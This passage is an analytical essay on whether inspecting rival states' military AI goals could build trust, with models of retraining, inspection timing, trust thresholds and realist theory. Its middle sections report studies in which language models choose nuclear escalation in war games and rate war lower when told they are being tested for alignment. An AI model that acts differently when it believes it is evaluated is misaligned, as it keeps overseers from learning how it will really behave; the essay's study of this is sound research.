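Patell and Guest warn that a guarantee that persisted through every generation would deliberately suppress the ability to modify an AI's goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. The same technology could also lock in principles that someone had chosen badly or maliciously. Finnveden and colleagues agree that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but add that some stability may be needed to keep bad values out. They think it is plausibly good for an institution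 to resist every change except those from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), binding commitments by AI systems can also leave people without recourse when the stakes are high, and can be used for extortion and brinkmanship. For example, A could publicly bind its system to fire unless B left a disputed island by noon. If engine trouble kept B's ships there past noon, nobody in A could call off the attack.

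So B should want A's government to be able to correct its system, even though A could then also remove the system's restraint. A rule that made changes slow and visible would be a reasonable compromise. Withdrawal clauses in arms treaties work similarly, since they usually require notice. Finke expects governments to revise their views on AI faster than on most other subjects, and therefore to prefer agreements that leave them a way out. The paper recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a treaty that limits AI development, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. A little over a quarter of the 86 agreements in an earlier study require less notice.

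A rule could require A to announce each retraining and let B test the new version before it went into service. A government planning to cheat would not announce anything, but it could no longer explain an unannounced change as routine maintenance, so B would learn more from finding one than it would without the rule.

### How long a secret change would leave B exposed

Suppose A changes its system on day 0, just after B's inspectors have left, and has the new version in service on day 14. B inspects every 90 days and needs 30 days to respond after detecting a change. The second column shows what would happen if B could detect the change within a day.

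| | Inspection every 90 days | Detection in one day |
|---|---|---|
| A changes its AI | day 0 | day 0 |
| The new version enters service | day 14 | day 14 |
| B detects the change | day 90 | day 1 |
| B completes its response | day 120 | day 31 |
| Time B is exposed | 106 days | 17 days |

B's exposure is the time it takes to detect the change plus the time it takes to respond, minus the time A needs to put the new version into service. Faster detection shortens this exposure by 89 days, after which B's slow response is the main problem. To avoid any exposure, B would have to respond within 13 days of detecting the change.

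Even then, the one-day figure favors B because it assumes B can see the retraining. If A trained a copy in secret and installed it on day 14, a fingerprint check would detect the replacement on day 15. B would finish responding on day 45, after 31 days of exposure.

B could also make its inspections less predictable. With a fixed schedule, A can always act the day after a visit. If inspectors instead had a 1 in 90 chance of arriving on any given day, the average gap between visits would be the same, but there would be about a 14% chance of them arriving before A's new version was in service.

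Present technology is closer to the slower column. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic inspections of data centres as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits it discusses, which include continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

B's cabinet would probably argue for much of the 30 days it had to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, describes how American officials assessed verification for the START nuclear treaty. They treated collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and taking countermeasures in time as separate steps. Before moving its aircraft or raising its alert level, B's cabinet would have to decide whether it had found an attack plan or a careless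 update.

Governments can shorten this stage by deciding beforehand how they will respond. Under the UN resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any party could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany made such a report in late August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

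### Presidents, uranium and weights

A human leader can change his mind faster than any AI developer can retrain a model. In June 2019 President Trump said he had called off air strikes on Iran ten minutes before they were due. A lasting change in what a state does usually takes longer, because many officials have to carry it out and some object. Trump campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal and took office in January 2017, but his first administration did not withdraw from it until May 2018, after a long public argument that any foreign government could follow.

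Retraining would cut out most of that delay. A new government could instill its aims in every copy of the system within two weeks, without having to persuade or replace any officers. The system would be more predictable than a cabinet between changes to its goals, but those changes would come with less warning.

Nuclear inspectors work with a similar interval called *breakout time*, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's at a year or more, and by 2021 it might have been a few months, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). In September 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, put it at 12 days, as Bernard (2023) reported.

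If inspections take place every 90 days and a response takes 30, a rival would need 120 days to detect and counter a breakout. It would have eight months to spare if the breakout took a year, but would be 108 days too late if it took 12 days. If a state can retrain its AI in 14 days, its rival would be 106 days too late.

The AI case is worse in one respect, because a state with enough uranium for a bomb still has to build the bomb. In 2026 American intelligence estimated that Iran was nine to twelve months from a weapon, according to a Reuters report relayed in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon*. A's missiles are already on their launchers, so a retrained system could use them on its first day in service.

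Uranium is also easier to monitor than an AI model. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that international inspectors and American officials were confident they would detect a breakout, even at a secret site. Nobody has good grounds for similar confidence about an AI model, which can be stored on a few disks.

Iran also shows how monitoring can fail over the life of an agreement. In February 2021 it stopped allowing the extra monitoring that the 2015 deal required, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* recounts that in May 2025 inspectors reported that Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium had grown by about half in three months, and that the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. Since then inspectors have lacked access to key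 facilities, and the state of the programme is unclear. If B bombed A's data centres, B's inspectors might likewise lose access, and copies of the weights might survive elsewhere.

The intervals in an agreement may also need to shorten over time. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower both pause AI development, and the pause is safe for the leader only if it can detect and respond to a secret advance before the follower catches up. The time available shrinks even when both sides comply, because their computing capacity keeps growing. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. A leader that took ten months to detect cheating would be safe at the start but too late a year later. These numbers are illustrative and not based on measurements of any country.

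Retraining would probably speed up for the same reason. If A could retrain and deploy its system in two days instead of 14, B would be exposed for 29 days even with one-day detection. A treaty that permanently fixed its inspection and response times would protect B a little less each year.

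## Why one goal allows many policies

Suppose A's government never retrains or replaces the system, or sends it secret instructions. B's inspectors have read its goal correctly, and the goal will be the same in ten years. B may still not know whether the system will launch the missiles next week, because predicting an action from a goal also requires knowing what the system believes and what options it has.

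### Motive, goal, policy and intention

Between a system's goal and its intention lies its *policy*, which is what it would do in every situation it might meet.

| | Example in state A |
|---|---|
| Motive | the government wants the country to be safe |
| Goal | minimise harm to A |
| Policy | strike first if an attack looks likely enough, otherwise wait |
| Intention | after this morning's reports, wait |

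*For a science of layered mechanisms*, a cognitive science paper, treats an intention as a goal that becomes active and then passes several checks against the agent's beliefs. The agent must think that the outcome is possible, and that it will not come about by itself or through someone else's efforts.

Two systems with the same goal can have opposite intentions. Both might aim to keep A safe from invasion by B. One plans to do nothing because it believes B's allies will restrain B, while the other plans to act because it believes nobody will.

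### When a defensive system strikes first

B's inspectors have verified that A's system aims to minimise harm to A, and they know how it measures harm. If A strikes first, B's surviving missiles do 40 units of damage to A. If B strikes first, A suffers 100. If nobody strikes, A suffers nothing. Let *p* be the system's estimate of the chance that B will attack. Like B weighing a preventive war, the system compares the expected harm from waiting, 100*p*, with the harm from striking first, 40, so it strikes when *p* is above 0.4.

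This goal is not aggressive, since B's land has no value under it. The inspectors can learn the rule exactly, but they cannot find today's value of *p* in the weights, because the system calculates it from reports that A's officials choose.

Suppose the system starts with an estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, that B is preparing an attack. Four true reports reach A's defence ministry. B has cancelled leave for its pilots and moved ammunition towards the border, and each of these facts is three times as likely if B is preparing an attack. But half of B's bombers are in for repairs and its reservists are at home for the harvest, and each of these is three times as likely if B is not preparing one. A system that sees all four reports stays at 10%, because they cancel out. If officials pass on only the two alarming ones, the odds rise to 9 to 9, the estimate reaches 50%, and the system strikes.

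The officials have not lied, altered the weights or ordered an attack. They may not want an attack, since an anxious analyst who thinks the harvest is irrelevant could select the same evidence. A well-designed system might infer that its evidence is probably incomplete, but it cannot weigh a report it has no information about.

Something like this happened to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. Under a programme called RYAN, Moscow told its intelligence officers abroad to look for signs of a Western nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in London's ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. The Soviet leaders did not attack, but RYAN could still frighten them whatever the West did.

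Officials also influence the decision when they draw up the list of options. Suppose A could disperse its missiles to hidden sites. This would cause 10 units of harm through disruption and cut the harm from an attack by B from 100 units to 50. The table shows the average harm to A from each choice.

| Estimated chance that B attacks | Wait | Disperse | Strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 40 |
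| 30% | 30 | 25 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 40 |
| 70% | 70 | 45 | 40 |

When dispersing its missiles is an option, the system strikes only if its estimate passes 60%. At 50%, it hides them. If it hasn't been told that the hidden sites exist, it starts a war at 50%, even though its goal and its beliefs about B are the same.

### Fear and greed

The system in this example is a security seeker, because it would never strike if it were sure that B was harmless. A greedy system would also consider what it could gain by striking. If it valued B's border province at 25, its net loss from a first strike would be only 15. With no option to disperse, it would then strike once it put the chance of B striking above 15%. If it valued the province at more than 40, it would strike even if it were certain that B would not.

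Charles Glaser, one of Rosato's critics, builds a theory of state behaviour on this distinction. He argues that a state's best policy depends on its motive, its material situation and what it believes about its rival's motive. A security seeker often does best by showing restraint. But if it thinks its rival is probably greedy, and if attacking first brings a large advantage, its best policy may be to compete hard or even to attack. Andrew Kydd is more hopeful. He argues that security seekers who can recognise each other have no reason to fight, so war usually requires at least one state that wants more than safety.

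Verified AI goals would let each state recognise the other's motive, which seems to be exactly what Kydd's argument requires, but one state could still attack the other. Suppose A and B have both given their missiles to systems with the 40% rule, and each has verified the other's. A's system knows that B's wants only safety, but it doesn't know what B's officials have been telling B's system. If it thinks there is an even chance that they have frightened B's system past 40%, it has to put the chance of an attack at 50%, and it strikes, even if B's system was at 5% all along.

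This war happens because each side can see the other's goal but not its estimate. If each side could also see the other's estimate, and both estimates were low, they would stay low.

Verifying the motive still helps B a good deal, because B now knows it can make itself safer by calming A, for instance by moving its ammunition back from the border or letting A's observers visit its airfields. These steps would achieve nothing against a greedy system that values the province at more than 40, and B would do better to spend the money on defences. Unfortunately, the same knowledge would also help B if it did plan to attack, because it would know how to keep A's estimate below 40% until the last day.

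### The same model in different crises

Researchers have measured how much the choices of ordinary language models vary in invented crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options, which ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne scored each option, with 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war.

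Nine of the games had no stated deadline and twelve did. Deadlines made the biggest difference to GPT-5.2:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest score in each game | 175 | 900 |

A score of 175 is a nuclear show of force, while 900 falls in the range for threats to launch a strategic nuclear attack. Claude Sonnet 4 had a median of about 850 in both conditions, so the size of the change depends on the model.

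Opponents that had watched GPT-5.2 hold back expected it to go on doing so. In one game it had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a large conventional attack for turn 19, and GPT-5.2 chose a wide campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. (The game includes random accidents that push a player's move up the scale, and one of them turned this choice into all-out war. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself.)

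Gemini and Claude chose different policies in a scenario about the fear that the other side would strike first. In one game, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated.

The percentages are rough because there were only 21 games. Each deadline was also part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the time limit from the rest of the scenario.

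A much larger experiment varied the question while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate, and could choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

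The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when the state was North Korea and in 10% when it was the United States. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response changed the rate by between −1.3 and +8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the differences between countries may be sensible, because real states have different nuclear doctrines.

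The same model also gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's answers, and a defence ministry could choose one with less. Otherwise B would have to treat A's policy as a set of probabilities, and would learn little from a single test.

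The two experiments show that a rival who knows which model a government uses, and has seen it behave well in one kind of crisis, should not expect the same in another. They don't show that a system with one fixed goal would vary this much, because nobody has verified these models' goals, and the models may have no single goal that explains their answers. The first-strike example shows why a rival would still face some of this uncertainty if the system's goal were perfectly stable.

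### Testing the policy as well as the goal

Supporters of inspection can reasonably reply that if the goal leaves the policy open, B can test the policy too. By running a copy of A's system through invented crises, B's experts would find the 40% threshold even if they could not read the system's weights. They would also learn how much each kind of report raises the estimate, and whether the system considers dispersing its missiles. Since a policy covers every situation, a complete set of tests would show B what A's system would do in any circumstances, which is most of what Rosato thinks great powers cannot learn about each other.

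The tests could never be quite complete, though. If a decision depends on five yes-or-no facts, there are 32 combinations to test. Twenty facts give about a million, which a computer could manage, and forty give about a trillion. B would not have to test them all, because most would follow a pattern, but an untested combination could be a dangerous exception. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers two states that sign an arms control agreement while each relies on its own AI model for decisions, and concludes that no current method can verify whether such a model will escalate catastrophically.

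Some of the gaps come from the conditions of the test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to play a leader deciding whether to start a war. Each question gave high or low forecasts for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The models rated their willingness to go to war from 0 to 100. In half of the 12,800 trials, the question began with a statement that the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

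That sentence cut the average rating from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models moved in the same direction. It also changed which fact had the largest effect, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths in 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, not because they all gave more weight to civilian deaths. B's experts might therefore get both the threshold and the reasons wrong. They might conclude that A's system would hold back from a war that killed many civilians, when in service its decision would depend mostly on whether A could win. Chupilkin notes that the sentence was unusually direct and that the experiment does not show that any model was being deceptive.

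The language of a test can also affect its result. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models advise a nuclear-armed country whose rival could not retaliate. When the two countries were evenly placed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. B could easily avoid this mistake by testing A's system in A's own language, but only if its experts knew that language mattered. Other conditions that nobody has noticed yet may also matter.

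**Classified inputs.** A's system would read secret intelligence that A would not show B. B's experts could test the system with an invented report that B's air force was preparing to attack, but they would not know whether A had actually received such a report. B would therefore know A's policy but not its present intention.

B has some influence over A's estimate, because many of the reports are about B. It can avoid moving ammunition in a tense week, but a frightened informant, a faulty radar or a third country that wants to spread alarm could still raise the estimate. A could offer to run the real reports through the system in a jointly checked data centre, but B would have to trust A's officials to load all of them, including the reassuring ones.

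**Unforeseen situations.** Testers can write only the scenarios they think of. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles because its satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real American attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles. The engineers who tested the satellites had evidently not expected that pattern of light, and perfect knowledge of A's goal would not have given an inspector any more reason to test for it.

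**Clauses that need interpretation.** "Minimise harm to A" does not specify how far ahead to look. Small yearly risks add up, as they did for B. At 3% a year, the total risk is 26% over ten years and 46% over twenty, so a system that had to make one final decision now would wait if it counted ten years and strike if it counted twenty. Real systems could reconsider later, which makes waiting more attractive, but somebody would still have to decide how much the distant future counts.

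Even a simple rule such as "never fire first" depends on what counts as an attack. In 1957 Israel declared that it would treat interference with its ships in the Straits of Tiran as an attack entitling it to self-defence. Egypt closed the straits to Israeli shipping in May 1967, and on 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Israel said it was acting in self-defence, and Egypt said Israel had started the war. An AI system with a rule against firing first could have launched the same strike if it used Israel's definition of an attack. B could test how A's system currently interprets a blockade, but if the system refers hard cases to A's lawyers, B would have to predict their answers.

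A could close much of this gap by giving its system a goal that leaves less to judgement, such as firing only after an enemy missile has landed on A's territory. The system would then not need to estimate what B might do, so officials' reports about B's pilots or harvests would not affect its decision to fire. In the example without dispersal, this rule changes nothing while the estimate is below 40%, because the system would have waited anyway. At 50% it adds 10 units of expected harm, and at 90% it adds 50, so a frightened government would be the least willing to accept it. The system would still have to tell a missile strike from an accident at an ammunition depot, but B could test for that mistake far more thoroughly than it could test a whole defence policy.

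## How much confidence a rival would need

B's experts will always leave some situations untested, so B's government cannot be certain what A's system will do. Mearsheimer's claim that states can never be certain of each other's intentions would therefore still be true even with very good inspections. But the claim matters only if B needs certainty. If B could safely stay out of an arms race once it was 70% sure of A's intentions, the claim would make little difference.

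### Trust as a threshold

According to E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side is willing to return cooperation, and mistrust as the belief that it would rather exploit it. A state willing to return cooperation is *benign*, and one that would rather exploit it is *malign*. B's trust in A is then the probability B gives to A being benign, and B should cooperate once that probability is high enough.

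Suppose B is benign and gets these payoffs:

| | A cooperates | A arms |
|---|---|---|
| B cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| B arms | 3 | 2 |

Assume for now that a benign A will cooperate and a malign A will arm. If B is 60% sure that A is benign, cooperating is worth 2.4 on average and arming 2.6, so B should arm. At 70%, cooperating is worth 2.8 and arming 2.7, so B should cooperate. The two options are worth the same when B is two-thirds sure.

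B gains 1 by cooperating with a benign A (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 by cooperating with a malign A (0 instead of 2). The confidence threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3.

Now suppose B would lose its capital if A exploited it, so that B's payoff in that case is −20 instead of 0. The loss is now 22 and the threshold is 22/23, or about 95.7%. B needs far more confidence than before, although nothing about A has changed.

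The threshold also depends on the decision. If B is only considering cancelling next year's order of interceptors, being cheated might leave it with a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and 50% confidence would be enough. B's government could therefore reasonably cancel the order while refusing to sign a disarmament treaty.

Even a benign A may be afraid of B, so it is too generous to assume that A will cooperate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, model uncertainty about a rival's preferences and uncertainty about a rival's beliefs as separate sources of conflict. Suppose B is 97% sure that A is benign, but thinks that one in ten benign governments in A's position would arm out of fear. B would then put the chance that A cooperates at about 87%. That is enough for B to cooperate if being exploited would leave it with 0, but not if it would lose 20. B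 could raise the chance that A cooperates by letting A inspect B's systems.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Imagine 200 states in A's position, 100 of them benign and 100 malign, so that B starts from even odds. A state passes if B's experts examine its AI and find no hostile goal. Suppose 95 of the benign states pass, and the other five fail because of a misreading or a harmless fault.

| | Strong inspection | Weak inspection |
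|---|---|---|
| Benign states that pass | 95 | 95 |
| Malign states that pass | 5 | 50 |
| Chance that a state that passes is benign | 95% | 66% |

After a strong inspection, B is 95% sure of A, just short of the 95.7% it needs if being exploited means a loss of 20. After a weak one, it is 66% sure, just short of the lower threshold of two thirds. B would cross the higher threshold if four malign states passed instead of five, and the lower one if 47 passed instead of 50.

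Even if B's experts were very good at reading goals, half of the malign states might pass, because intentions can stay hidden in the people who command the AI, in its later retraining, and in the latitude its goal leaves to policy. Suppose each of these would let a malign state pass in one case out of five, independently of the others. Even if B's experts never misread a goal, they would catch only 51 of the 100 malign states (100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and pass 49. B would then be only 66% sure that a passing state was benign. B's confidence could easily be lower, since a malign government would look for whichever of the three worked best.

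Repeating the same inspection would add little. If a state passed only because its system obeys a hostile president, it will pass every time. B would learn more from a different kind of check, such as tracing who can give the system orders or comparing the running file with the one B's experts tested.

B's prior confidence in A also matters. A government that was already 90% sure of A would be about 94% sure after a weak inspection, almost as confident as a government that began at 50% and carried out a strong inspection. A government that began at 20% would reach only 83% after a strong inspection. Years of ordinary dealings with A could therefore raise B's confidence as much as a strong inspection would.

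### When A refuses

A might not let the inspectors in. By one argument, B should then assume the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods, and it is easy to adapt to missile systems.

Suppose A's system is one of four types, which would fire first in 0, 10, 30 or 60 out of 100 simulated crises, and B considers the four equally likely. If A would refuse inspection whatever its type, B would assume the average, 25. A would then do better to allow inspection if its number were 0 or 10. Knowing this, B would take a refusal to mean 30 or 60 and assume 45, so A would also gain from inspection if its number were 30. That leaves only 60, so B can infer from a refusal that A has the most dangerous system.

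The argument assumes that A loses nothing by being inspected, which is wrong for most military systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against a race to build superintelligent AI, draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who conclude that the transparency-security tradeoff is the main reason arms control is rare. In related work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that the tradeoff is worse when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is built into much of the economy and the armed forces.

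AI in general has both problems. A's missile controller might share most of its weights with the systems that run A's air traffic control and collect its taxes, so B's inspectors would learn about all three. Patell and Guest add that a state may want to keep a rival from learning how to build more capable AI. A benign government could refuse inspection for any of these reasons.

How much B can learn from a refusal depends on how common such reasons are. Suppose that 90 of the 100 malign states would refuse. If only five of the benign ones would, a refusal lowers B's confidence that the state is benign from 50% to about 5%. If 60 of the benign ones would, B's confidence falls only to 40%.

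A state's refusal to allow inspections can mislead other governments about its weapons. Iraq kept United Nations weapons inspectors out from the end of 1998 until November 2002, and many governments concluded that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion in 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein told his FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was than about how the United States would react to the refusal.

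B can make a refusal more informative by offering an inspection that is less burdensome for A, for example in a jointly checked data centre. If A refuses that too, there are fewer innocent explanations for its refusal.

### Small steps first

B can also learn about A by taking a limited risk and watching what A does. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that benign states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than malign ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They usually should be more willing, because both kinds lose equally when exploited, but only the malign kind gives up something it wants when it refrains from exploiting the other.

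*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model, in which the first round is a smaller or larger copy of the second. Both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate, see what the other did, and choose again. If the first round is too small, malign states will cooperate in it to set up a bigger betrayal in the second. If it is too large, benign states will not dare to cooperate. At sizes in between, only benign states cooperate, so they can trust a rival that did. Offensive realists, who think insecurity drives states to seek as much power as they can, call this the Goldilocks problem and doubt that the right size is ever available. Kydd proved that it always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at first.

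But it can be very narrow. Suppose a malign state has the payoffs in the first table with the 4 and the 3 swapped, so that it prefers exploiting its rival to cooperating. Both sides start at even odds.

| Payoff from being exploited | Trust needed to cooperate once | Size of first round that reveals benign states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% to 200% of the second |
| −20 | 96% | 8.7% to 9.5% of the second |

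If the main agreement covered 200 missiles on each side and being exploited would be disastrous, the first step would have to cover 18 or 19 of them. With 17, a malign state would cooperate to seem benign, and with 20, a benign state would refuse. No government knows its rival's payoffs well enough to choose a number that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes also tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. They played 24 to 43 games in each session, for stakes of up to $2 in the first round and $1 in the second. A computer paired the players at random, assigned each to be benign or malign, and told them only the chance (a third, a half or two thirds) that their partner was benign. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. With these payoffs, a benign player needed to be 50% sure that a partner was benign to cooperate in a single round.

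The players broadly followed the model. Fewer than 60% of first-round cooperators were benign when the first round was small, but nearly 85% were when it was large. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round after a medium-sized first round, but still far less often than the model predicts. When the initial chance of a benign partner was one third, 60 to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even when the first round was worth 0.4 to 1 times as much as the second. For two of the four sizes in that range, Kydd's theory predicts that every benign pair would cooperate.

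Ministers deciding about missiles would have advisers and more time than students playing for a dollar or two. But the students' choice was easier in other ways, because they knew the exact odds and payoffs, as ministers in a crisis would not, and they were not risking their country. If B's ministers are as wary as these students, they will want more evidence than the arithmetic requires.

### Whether partial reassurance would do

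B needs a different level of confidence to disarm than to leave A alone. Patell and Guest address the second decision. They ask how the United States could dissuade its rivals from a preventive war over an AI system that might give the United States a decisive advantage, and they think partial reassurance could be enough. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Restraint only has to reduce the risk of that threat far enough to dissuade the rival from war.

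In the preventive-war example from the discussion of retraining, B would lose 10 by attacking now and 100 in a later defeat, so it could tolerate a 10% risk of defeat. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would get it first, and a 50% chance that A would then use it against B. The risk of defeat is 15%, so B attacks. If A's openness about its AI reduces the last figure to 30%, the risk falls to 9% and B waits. B would still be foolish to disarm when it sees a 30% chance that A is malign, but it has enough confidence not to start a war. Patell and Guest add that the reassurance might not have to last forever, because B could expect to catch up with A.

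Katzke and Futerman make the more ambitious claim that states could avoid racing to build superintelligence at all, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People often model arms races as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict and advanced AI lists this among the most prominent examples of such models. In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence in a rival's restraint would help, because even a state that was certain of it would still arm.

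Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt. If the technology is as powerful as the advocates of racing believe, then building it could provoke a war, cause its makers to lose control of it, or give a few people at home enough power to end democracy. A government that understood this would prefer that nobody build it, and would race only if it expected its rival to race.

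In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Holding back therefore gains a state 8 if its rival also holds back and loses it 1 if the rival races, so it is the better choice as long as the rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back. They conclude that even very imperfect verification could be enough. Its main role might be to establish some initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other keep to the agreement.

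The low threshold depends on their assumption that losing the race is barely worse than running it. If losing were worth −100 instead of 0, the threshold would be 93%. The threshold is also high in another of their examples, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, which it considers just as bad as losing control. They acknowledge that the United States should go ahead on those figures. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

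Their best reply is that racing may be much more dangerous than that. If the chance of losing control were 60%, the United States could hold back even if it were only a little over 40% sure that China would too. Much of the disagreement is about how likely a race is to end in disaster, which political scientists cannot settle by studying intentions. The argument also works only if both governments see the danger. A leader who is sure his engineers can control the system might want to race alone, and his rival would have to allow for that.

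Realists can answer that survival is a special case. In the first game, if being exploited were worth −1,000, B would have to be 99.9% sure of A. As the loss grows, the threshold approaches certainty, so Mearsheimer needs only his claim that states cannot be certain to explain why they arm. Some offensive realists go further and say that a state must act as if its rival were certainly hostile, however unlikely hostility is.

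Yoder and Haynes reject this as an account of rational behaviour, because a rational state cannot ignore evidence about its rival, but they allow that it may describe how frightened people behave. The realist calculation also has to include the dangers of arming, since B's new missiles could frighten A into a war that destroys both countries. If we change the payoff for mutual arming in the first table from 2 to −900, and the payoff for being exploited from 0 to −1,000, the threshold is 99%. If the payoffs are −999 and −1,000, it is 50%. The confidence B needs therefore depends less on how terrible defeat would be than on how much B thinks holding back raises the chance of defeat.

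## Whether realism would fail if intentions were known

If B's inspectors succeed completely, B's government will know for certain what A intends today and what A will do in any future crisis. Mearsheimer accepted that his theory could not survive proof that states can communicate their intentions, but political scientists have also explained how war can break out between states that know everything about each other, and those explanations would still hold.

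### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

Mearsheimer derives his theory from five assumptions, which an essay on E-IR (the website E-International Relations) traces to his 2001 book, *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every great power has weapons it could use to attack others.
3. No state can be certain that others will not use their weapons against it.
4. States want above all to survive.
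5. States think rationally about how to survive.

Mearsheimer concludes that great powers fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain as much power as they can. Of his assumptions, only the third concerns intentions, and some of his conclusions depend on it more than others.

| Conclusion | If states knew each other's intentions |
|---|---|
| States rely on themselves | B would still have no police to call if A attacked |
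| States fear each other | B would fear only states that it knew would harm it |
| States seek as much power as they can | B would have no need to arm against a state that it knew would never harm it |

Realists disagree about how much their theory depends on the third assumption. Kenneth Waltz, who founded the structural branch of realism, claimed that his theory needed to assume only anarchy and the wish to survive. In the 2006 interview, Mearsheimer said Waltz was wrong, because those two assumptions cannot produce competition for security unless states are also uncertain about each other's intentions. He has a point, since a hundred armed states with no police would be in no danger if none of them would ever attack and all of them knew it.

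### States that want only safety

The political scientist Randall Schweller made a related argument in 1996 against fellow realists who used the security dilemma to explain war. If all states want only safety and everyone knows it, nobody has anything to fear. If some states are greedy and everyone knows which ones, the others are in danger, but they face no dilemma because they know whom to arm against. Schweller thought realists had paid too little attention to greedy states, which start wars to gain something.

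Kydd (1997) also argues that security seekers who can recognise each other have no reason to fight. If both arguments are right, B could stop guarding against A once inspection had shown that A was content with what it had.

The argument is strongest when both states are content with what they have. But two states that want only safety can still want the same thing, such as a hill that overlooks both capitals. Each government may want to hold the hill purely for defence, and inspecting the other's AI would only confirm that the other government wants it too. They would then have to bargain over it.

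### War between states with no secrets

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from a puzzle about such bargains. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from a war, so both would do better by splitting the province evenly. Since war is always costly, rational states should nearly always be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting.

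Fearon finds two main reasons why states might fight anyway. One is that each state has private information about its strength or resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it to get better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, for example, Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Tsar's government refused, largely because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese had a much better picture of both sides' forces, but the Russians would not have believed them if they had said their army was good, and explaining how they planned to win might have ruined the plan.

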